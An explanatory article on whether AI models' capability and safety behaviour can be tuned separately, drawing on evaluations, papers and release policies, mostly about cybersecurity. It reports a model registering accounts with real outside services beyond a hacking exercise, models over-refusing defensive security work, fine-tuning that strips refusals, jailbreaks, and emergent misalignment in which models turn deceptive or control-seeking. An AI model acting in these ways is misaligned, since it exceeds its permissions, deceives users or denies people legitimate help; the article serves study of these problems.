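# Whether the capability and safety behaviour of AI models can be tuned independently

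## What it means to tune capability and safety behaviour independently

Programmers use large language models, which learn from large collections of text and code, to write, check and repair software. The companies that build these models want them to excel at this work but to refuse requests for help breaking into other people's computers. Whether a developer can change one of these behaviours without affecting the other is partly a question about training and partly a question about how to measure the effect.

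Hacking is a hard case because it overlaps so much with repair. To fix a vulnerability (a software flaw that someone could abuse), a model has to recognise it, and to check that the fix holds, the model needs some idea of what an attacker would try. An attacker needs the same knowledge, which security researchers call dual use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, describes even the basic skill of spotting a vulnerability as dual use, because it helps attackers exploit the flaw and helps defenders patch it first.

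The wording of a request often doesn't help tell honest users from attackers either. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The user could be the owner testing the product or an attacker starting a break-in. If the model also writes an exploit (working code that abuses the flaw), it does most of an attacker's technical work, and if it then finds targets and runs the exploit against them, it does nearly all of it. A developer has to decide where in that sequence the model should start refusing, but penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, have honest reasons to ask for much of it.

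### What a model can do and what it will do

Capability means what a model can do when it tries and nothing blocks it. Safety behaviour means what the model chooses to do or decline, including refusing harmful requests and respecting limits on its own actions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the two can diverge in either direction: a perfectly obedient model may help a criminal, and a model may break rules while trying to be helpful. OpenAI (2026) reported an example of such rule-breaking in August. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had set OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a hacking exercise on simulated networks. While trying to solve it, the model registered accounts with real outside services that were not part of the exercise.

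A model's capability and safety behaviour both come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from broad text and code. Post-training then shapes its skills, conduct and refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes this later stage as making the model an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's written statement of values. Developers now get much of their progress in ability from post-training as well, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises an international scientific assessment, so they can't simply work on ability in one stage and conduct in the next. Post-training adds new skills and refusals together, in the same set of internal numbers (the model's weights).

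A refusal can also come from outside the model. Most large developers surround their models with safety classifiers, separate systems that monitor traffic and block or reroute some of it. With Claude Opus 5, a small detector checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, whose assessment helps determine whether to block the conversation. This matters for independent tuning because a developer can switch off a classifier for one customer, but can't switch off behaviour trained into the model's weights in the same way.

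OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that show how much of the refusing a model may do without outer guardrails. Daybreak is the company's programme for giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions. On a test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the outer guardrails removed. A retrained version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95.0%. On these requests, then, nearly all the resistance came from the model itself, and retraining removed it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at hacking, and the test measures only how often a model responds, not whether the response works. The outer guardrails probably matter more on ordinary defensive requests, which the model itself is more willing to answer and which OpenAI acknowledges the guardrails can block.

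These refusals do not imply that the model has lost the underlying ability. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and classify most refusal training as suppression. The Frontier Model Forum likewise holds that safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact, and that further training can undo this change. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can also run the model without the classifiers.

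### Four questions that sound like one

People who ask whether capability and safety are separable may have any of these in mind:

1. Can a developer change what a model refuses while its ability stays fixed?
2. Can a developer lower one dangerous ability, such as writing exploits, while general ability stays fixed?
3. Can a model get better at coding without getting better at offensive hacking?
4. Do a model's refusals survive when its developer trains new abilities into it?

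A yes to one of these questions settles little about the rest. Changing what a model refuses only requires changing its conduct, and the Daybreak figures suggest that conduct can change a great deal. Lowering a single ability requires changing what the model knows. Developers can try to do this by leaving chosen material out of the training data (data filtering) or by training a finished model further to remove knowledge (unlearning). Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning often leaves traces from which the knowledge can re-emerge, and that a model may be able to rebuild a missing skill from harmless parts that nobody thought to remove. They answer that even imperfect removal makes an attacker's task harder, which seems right, but this achieves less than taking the ability away.

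Hacking ability can improve along with coding ability whether or not a developer intends it. Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but found it generally stronger at them than its predecessor and attributed the difference to general improvement. A developer in that position might have perfect control over whether the model refuses hacking requests and still have no control over how well it can hack.

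Another worry is that refusals may not survive later training. A company may finish a model that refuses the right requests, then spend months training it on harder programming tasks. If that training weakens the refusals, the developer can still tune capability and safety separately, but has to keep doing it. The opposite worry is that safety training reduces capability. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, and they have trouble telling which part of post-training causes any given loss because the parts are mixed together.

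Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to treat the control of dangerous capabilities as a separate goal from alignment, the broader effort to make models follow human intentions and values. They argue that alignment depends on context, which an attacker can fake, and that some abilities should be off limits no matter who asks. Their example is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. The argument is much stronger for pathogens than for cybersecurity, where many people write exploits as part of their jobs and a limit that ignored context would block them too.

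### Three measurements

A test of independent tuning needs at least three measurements: capability with the safeguards off, the refusal rate on harmful requests, and the refusal rate on harmless requests (over-refusal).

The safeguards have to be off for the capability test because a refused task scores zero whether or not the model could have done it. Refusals can change while ability stays the same. Linder and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they wrote two requests for identical actions with different opening remarks. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other.

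Testers therefore use a helpful-only version of a model, one without refusal training or other safeguards. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that ordinary models often refuse to answer the questions needed to test for dangerous capabilities. Other testers use the production model and remove only the outer safeguards, which leaves the model's own refusals in place. AISI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, disabling the classifiers, as OpenAI put it, to measure underlying capability. The model still carried out the exercise, presumably because AISI presented it as a capture-the-flag contest, a standard form of hacking practice. But a tester who relies on the model's cooperation has to check that it is performing as well as it can.

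Even then, the score is better read as a lower bound, because more time, better tools or a larger computing budget might raise it. In its tests on Claude Opus 5, for example, AISI said it expected higher limits on the amount of text per attempt to improve the results.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the production classifiers, and found that 96.34% of responses did not assist the harm, compared with 97.46% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. (This measure is slightly broader than a refusal rate because it also counts safe partial answers.) High refusal rates should be compared by how often the models fail, because a gap of about one point can be a large relative change. Here, harmful responses rose from 2.54% to 3.66%, a 44% increase. Anthropic traced the gap mainly to questions about illegal drugs and disordered eating,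 so it is not evidence about hacking.

OpenAI likewise runs its safety evaluations on the model without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. A complete evaluation also needs to test the model with all safeguards switched on, because that is the system an attacker faces.

The other two numbers can mislead without a measure of over-refusal, since a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate and no use. Claude Opus 5, again without classifiers, declined 0.09% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher rate in real defensive work. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests that student teams had made while defending live systems in a national competition. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, the work of making a computer harder to attack.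 They also refused more often when the students said they had permission, at 21.8% against 11.6% for the other requests. When the researchers removed the claims of permission, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

The two over-refusal figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but very little of that difference should count as progress between 2024 and 2026. Campbell and colleagues counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. More importantly, an over-refusal rate depends on which harmless requests are tested. Their prompts came from people under attack, who have to talk about attacks, whereas Anthropic's covered every sort of sensitive topic.

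Newer systems still have this problem. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, which OpenAI later traced to its own models that were being tested. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their requests were blocked because the logs were full of real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on their own machines. The following month Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

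One error rate can also fall while the other rises. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. Both rates are needed to judge whether such a change is an improvement.

### How ability and refusals combine

Keeping the refusal rate stable may not be enough when a model becomes more capable. Suppose a model solves 40% of exploit tasks when it doesn't refuse, and it refuses 95% of harmful requests. Out of 100 such requests, it accepts 5 and solves 2. If its developer then trains a stronger model that solves 80% and refuses equally often, 4 in 100 requests succeed. The refusal rate, which is the usual measure of safety behaviour, hasn't changed, but the number of successful attacks has doubled. To get back to 2, the developer has to raise the refusal rate to 97.5%, so that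 the model accepts only 2.5 requests in 100.

If a model has ability *a* and refusal rate *r*, the share of harmful requests that succeed is *a* × (1 − *r*). To keep that share constant when ability doubles, the share of requests the model doesn't refuse must halve. On a fixed set of tasks, ability can't exceed 100%, and at that point a refusal rate of 98% would hold successes at 2%. But stronger models can also do tasks that no earlier model could, and a fixed set leaves those out.

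The multiplication assumes that solving and refusing are statistically independent, meaning that the 5 requests the model accepts are neither easier nor harder for it than the 95 it refuses. This isn't guaranteed. The model might be able to do all 5 tasks or none of them, so the true number of successes could be anywhere from 0 to 5, whether its ability is 40% or 80%. Requests for complete, difficult attacks may be the easiest to recognise as harmful, so the requests the model accepts could be mostly simple. But the people best at disguising requests may be skilled attackers who want difficult things, which would make the accepted requests harder.

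Measuring the product directly avoids the assumption. Anthropic does a version of this by giving an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the safeguarded model and using a program to check whether the attack reached its goal. Allowing many calls matters because real attackers can try again. If each try in the invented example were independent, ten tries at a 2% success rate would give an 18% chance of at least one success, and ten at 4% would give 34%.

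The extra refusals can also affect harmless requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stronger model receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful. Raising its refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 97.5% prevents two or three successful attacks. If the same change makes the model decline one more in every hundred harmless requests, it turns away 99 more of them.

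## 2019 to 2023: safety training as a cost to capability

A developer can only weigh missed attacks against needless refusals if its model refuses some requests. GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, did not refuse requests. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it would continue almost anything a user typed. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company warned that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), and published a version about 8% of that size, though it said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

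### Choosing who gets the model

OpenAI came to call its plan a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages it looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with outside researchers. Holding back the larger versions was a crude way to limit ability, because a smaller model was worse at harmless writing as well as at propaganda. OpenAI's only other control was over who received the model, and it lost that control once it published the weights, because anyone could then train them further. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, trained GPT-2 further and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy.

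OpenAI expected others to build equivalent models and mainly hoped to gain time for discussion. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported Cornell research in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked among the GPT-2 samples.

In November, OpenAI reported that people had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The credibility scores were the better reason to publish, because withholding a model that is hardly more convincing than one already available protects few people. The lack of known misuse is harder to interpret, because OpenAI couldn't be aware of every threat, as it acknowledged, and nobody knows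 what would have happened if it had released the full model in February.

Staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 review of release methods, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through a hosted service in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days later.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as largely negative, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure,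 the practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until it is patched. It argued that no vendor could patch the public's susceptibility to fake news, so delaying the release would not make it safer.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy suits destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but not deceptive ones. He wrote that photo editing did little damage once everyone knew about it, and he expected the same of generated text. The magazine also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more heavily than ever on social media for the truth.

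Both criticisms are weaker when the danger is hacking. Knowing that attackers have exploits doesn't protect an unpatched computer, and software vendors can use a delay to fix flaws.

### The alignment tax

By 2021 researchers were turning models like GPT-2 into assistants. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) examined whether this reduced the models' performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Researchers measure the tax by giving a model the same test before and after the change in its behaviour and subtracting the second score from the first. They call an increase in the score a bonus.

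Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tried a very light intervention. They did no safety training and only placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each request. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the added conversations, presumably because the extra text interfered with their responses, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, scores fell only slightly at every model size. The researchers warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

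In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried a stronger method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to users' requests and ranked answers from the models. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 further with those predictions as a reward.

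At first the training lowered scores on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss by mixing in text from pretraining, so that the model kept practising its original task while it learned the new one. In simplified form, the training maximised

reward − *β* × drift + *γ* × fit

where the reward is the predicted human approval, drift is how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage, and fit is how well it still predicts pretraining text. *β* and *γ* set the weight of each term, and in the first version *γ* was zero. These are the scores for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters:

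| Test (out of 100) | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | none | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | a few | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | none | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | a few | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation | none | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
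| HellaSwag | a few | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | none | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English translation | a few | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in pretraining text helped on every test, though it doubled the length of this training stage. Penalising drift more heavily did not work as well. On a smaller model, even raising *β* to 100 times its usual value did not recover the lost scores. One likely reason is that the penalty only measured drift on customers' requests, so the model could still get worse at other things.

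The DROP scores suggest that some of the tax wasn't a loss of capability. The final model scored 12 points below GPT-3 without worked examples, but only 2 points below with a few. So few examples can't teach a model to reason about passages, so the final model probably still had most of the ability and had changed how it responded to the test.

Contractors preferred answers from the final model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But the training had mostly taught it to follow instructions, including harmful ones, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness and left refusals for later work. When they asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a string of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave advice. Their results therefore measure how much capability a model lost when it was trained to follow instructions. That training also made any harmful knowledge it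 had easier to use.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to be harmless as well as helpful. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to try to provoke models into harmful answers and mark which of two answers was worse, and the researchers used these choices in the reward. Small models' scores then fell across a wide range of tests, which the researchers called severe taxes. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before on tests without worked examples and about the same on tests with them. When the researchers applied the training to models already specialised in code, their programming scores rose as well. Asked whether alignment training compromises capability, Bai and colleagues concluded that the answer for large models was "an almost-categorical no". They expected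 large models to forget less during further training, and cautioned that experiments on small models alone could mislead.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A scoring model trained on only one of these goals did much worse than chance at judging the other, although larger scoring models handled the two together better. Standard capability tests are poor at detecting when safety training makes a model less helpful, because they contain few questions that a cautious model would be likely to refuse.

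### GPT-4 before and after safety training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the comparison on a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. The finished model also responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but because this figure compares two different models, it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-4 both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, to avoid making it overcautious.

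A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it assigns 80% probability to each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them are right. GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pretraining but significantly less so after post-training. *SuperHF* (2023) found that the effect depends on the starting model. RLHF slightly improved calibration in LLaMA, a model from Meta, but worsened it in a version that already followed instructions.

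By 2023 developers had good evidence that they could train a large model's behaviour with little loss of average ability. The before-and-after comparisons covered reading, translation, exams and ordinary programming, but did not measure whether the training changed a model's ability to write exploits or do anything else dangerous. An exam average can stay level while one narrow skill gets much worse or better. GPT-4 was also weak at programming by later standards, rating below the fifth percentile on the contest site Codeforces. In 2026 the size of the loss from safety training is still an open question. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) links the loss to trouble with multi-turn conversations, and *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls the relationship between capability scores and the robustness of safety "under-characterized".

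### Thresholds for dangerous ability

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which based the safeguards a model needed on how dangerous its capabilities were. Anthropic modelled the policy's levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could do using search engines or textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities during training and to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It would release a level 3 model only if expert attackers could not get meaningful help from it towards causing a catastrophe.

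OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity. A model would rate high in cybersecurity if, for example, it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI would rate each model before and after safeguards. It would release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any that still rated critical.

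Under these rules, a model rated high for hacking ability could still be released publicly if its safeguards brought the second rating down to medium. Both companies assumed that a model with dangerous capabilities could still be safe to release. In 2019 OpenAI had no such option with GPT-2, and could prevent misuse only by withholding the whole model. Capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards) also partly provided the risk assessment that EFF had asked for, although each company still set its own thresholds and judged its own results.

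The early work on the alignment tax supports this assumption only in part. It showed that developers could add refusals with little loss of capability, but a threshold policy also needs those refusals to hold when skilled people try to get round them. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training, still worked. If an attacker can get the same help by rewording a request, the model's rating with safeguards should be close to its rating without them. The policies also depend on finding the ability in time, since a test that underrates a model will not trigger the safeguards the model needs.

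Refusals offer even less protection if someone steals the weights, because the thief can remove them with further training. Both policies therefore required tighter security for more capable models, and OpenAI based that requirement on the model's rating before safeguards were applied.

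## 2023 onwards: changing refusals without changing ability, and the reverse

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. Companies often train a finished model further to adapt it to a particular job, so researchers began to ask whether a model that gains an ability this way loses some of its refusals.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured ability and safety together. They trained four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and science questions, and gave each version 1,840 harmful requests. The larger Llama model's ability improved a great deal, while its safety behaviour changed only a little. After training on mathematics, its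 accuracy rose from 46% to 68%, and harmful responses rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. After training on science questions, its accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, and harmful responses fell to 3.6%.

Harmful responses generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then rarer again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not explain the recovery, but it means an experiment that stops after one pass may overestimate the damage.

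### Where refusals sit in a model

If a model's refusals depended on a part that did nothing else, a developer could adjust that part without changing the model's other behaviour. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for such a part. They used two pairs of open models, each with a safety-trained model and a matching one without that training. In each pair, they copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other, so any new refusals had to come from the copied weights.

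Each layer of a language model contains attention weights, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward weights, which process the information at each word. Zong and colleagues ran their largest test on one of two pairs of models, using 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. The partner refused 61 of the requests after they copied the safety-trained model's feed-forward weights into it, but only 8 when they copied the attention weights instead. When they searched for the best combination of feed-forward layers, the same four layers near the middle ranked first every time in both pairs.

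The same transplanted feed-forward weights also made the partner refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests, which the researchers had picked because safety training had caused trouble with them. Copying six of the seven groups of layers instead of all seven raised refusals of harmful requests from 61 to 64 and lowered refusals of harmless ones from 33 to 23. The effect of changing one group evidently depends on the others.

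None of this means that safety is a separate part of the model. The experiment measured only refusals, and it did not test whether the weights that carry them have other functions. They probably do, since models also rely on feed-forward weights to recall facts. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for directions in models' weights and internal activity that were specific to safety and found none. The directions with the strongest effect on behaviour amplified both usefulness and harmfulness.

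Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, pushed the internal activity of models towards refusal and tested them on 200 general-knowledge questions. A Llama model fell from 35.5% correct to 16.5% under a mild push and to zero under a stronger one. A Gemma model, from Google, stayed between 53% and 55%. The pushes may not have been equally strong relative to each model's normal activity, but the overlap between refusal and ability seems to differ from model to model. The same model also computed its refusals differently after different kinds of safety training, so a developer who located refusals in one model couldn't assume they would be in the same place in the next.

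### What safety training costs

A developer can also skip the search and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared adapters with full training, which adjusts all the weights. They taught refusals to three open models using 4,000 jailbreak attempts paired with safe answers. One version of full training also included 12,000 ordinary examples.

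| Model | Training | Harmful responses to jailbreaks (%) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| | Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| | Full, mixed | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| | Adapter, refusals only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
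| | Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| | Full, mixed | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| | Adapter, refusals only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| | Full, refusals only | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| | Full, mixed | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.85 |
| | Adapter, refusals only | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |

The adapters prevented most of the harmful responses and lowered the score on each of these ability tests by at most 3.5 points. Full training on refusals alone was even more effective against jailbreaks, but it left two models below 10% on MMLU. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so a model that still answered but had lost the relevant knowledge would get about a quarter right by chance. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions, which probably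 explains much of the apparent loss of ability.

Programming scores fell least, with no version in the table losing more than 4 points. But a different training method, which also changed all the weights and used only safety data, cut the Mistral model's programming score from 40 to 22. The test also covers short, ordinary programs rather than security work.

Mou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the adapters add refusals with little loss of ability. An adapter adds a change Δ*W* to one of the model's weight matrices, *W*. They found that Δ*W* acts mostly along directions perpendicular to those *W* already uses, so the two interfere little, and they conclude that safety occupies a largely separate subspace. Their measurements support the narrower claim that a developer can add refusals without disturbing much else. This claim is compatible with the finding in *Safety Subspaces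 are Not Linearly Distinct* that no direction is used only for safety.

The order of the training examples matters too. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started with three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose refusals other people had already removed. They trained these models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and makes the safe one more likely. They ordered the examples from easy to hard.

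The models evidently learned to refuse harmful requests well beyond the training examples. On three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training data, they gave harmful responses about 85% of the time before training, 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after the reordered version. For requests about malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, the rate was 24.2% after standard DPO and 3.8% after the reordered version.

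Reordering lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and over-refusal stayed near zero. The 13.6-point safety gain and the MMLU loss are both relative to standard DPO, so the loss is only the part of the alignment tax that reordering adds. Kumar and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3 and found that standard DPO left more harmful responses in the larger models. They did only one run at each size, but the result is a reason not to assume that safety training gets easier as models grow. Bai and colleagues' 2022 results on large models were about how the training affected ability rather than how well it worked.

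Over-refusal was a much larger cost in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. They trained three base models to refuse, using three methods: imitating safe answers, imitating answers that began with written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and a preference method called ORPO. They measured over-refusal with harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

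| Training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 0.4 |
| Imitation | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| ORPO | 3.4 | 31.6 |

ORPO nearly eliminated the jailbreaks but made the model decline almost a third of the harmless prompts. Over-refusal was similar in the Llama and Qwen models, at 34.4% and 32.0%. Training with reasoning kept over-refusal low in the Gemma model, but that model scored only 40% to 44% on the general-knowledge questions, against 53% to 55% after plain imitation. The low over-refusal did not carry over to Llama (42.8%) or Qwen (24.0%).

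A model can also learn from its own answers. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model a written safety policy and trained a second copy, which could not see the policy, to respond as the first did. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training on safe example answers cut unsafe responses from 31.5% to 8.0%, but lowered the average score on three difficult knowledge and mathematics tests from 43.8 to 38.0. The new method cut unsafe responses to 7.0% without lowering the average, which was 44.6. However, the model became somewhat less helpful, answering 88.8% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, down from 94.4%.

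Accuracy can fall steeply as a developer pushes for more safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested a kind of adapter designed to preserve a model's existing safety training while it learns a new task. For the larger Llama model learning mathematics, the most accurate version of this adapter cut harmful responses from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The safest version reduced harmful responses to 2.5%, but its accuracy was 49.7%, barely above the 45.9% the model scored before the mathematics training.

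Results also vary between models. *Chain of Risk* (2026) adjusted the internal activity of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. One model with 7 billion parameters gave about 41% fewer unsafe responses and lost 1.8 points of average accuracy. Another model lost considerably more accuracy.

A careful developer can add refusals to small and medium-sized open models while lowering scores on standard ability tests by zero to about four points, though careless training can do far more damage. Over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests, is often a bigger drawback than the lower scores.

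### What training for ability does to conduct

Training that has nothing to do with refusals can also change how a model behaves. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that did not involve code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated areas.

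*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts two comparisons from the original experiment that help explain it. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching. The insecure code was much the same whether or not it was meant for teaching, so its technical content can't have been the main cause. The models seem to have learned what the other examples implied about the assistant, that it harms users without telling them.

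This is encouraging for a developer who wants to train a model on vulnerable code for defensive work, but the protection may be incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which the teaching version raised misalignment significantly above its starting level, though less than the deceptive version did.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals. A model that has lost refusals helps with harmful requests more often, while an emergently misaligned one may do harm even when the request is innocent. The type of harm also depends on the training. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things.

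Papers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls it robust across model families, sizes and training methods. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly the largest, and that Dickson found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured a large effect in one model, whose deception score rose 23.1 percentage points after training on insecure code, and mentions other work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. Models that were better aligned at the start worsened more (correlation −0.60), although this may only mean that some models are more sensitive to any further training.

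Some of the disagreement may come from the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples could undo the misalignment almost immediately. This quick recovery depended largely on the length of the responses in the data, and it disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. Emergent misalignment occurs in some models, but on this evidence a developer can't predict whether a given model will show it.

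Retraining such a model to remove its misalignment can hide the problem instead. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. After that, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the instructions made the setting resemble a coding task, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. A developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed this, and coding assistants are used mostly for coding tasks.

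Teaching a model to reason through long tasks changes it much more than training it on one kind of code, and may also weaken refusals. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks in a simulated environment with 53 tools, including web search and a terminal. Qwen3-235B comes in a standard version, Instruct, and a reasoning version, Thinking. When the models had to choose their own tools, Instruct refused 74.4% of the harmful tasks and Thinking refused 27.2%. When the researchers supplied the right tool for each step, the rates rose to 93.9% and 70.1%. Neither version refused more than 2% of the harmless tasks.

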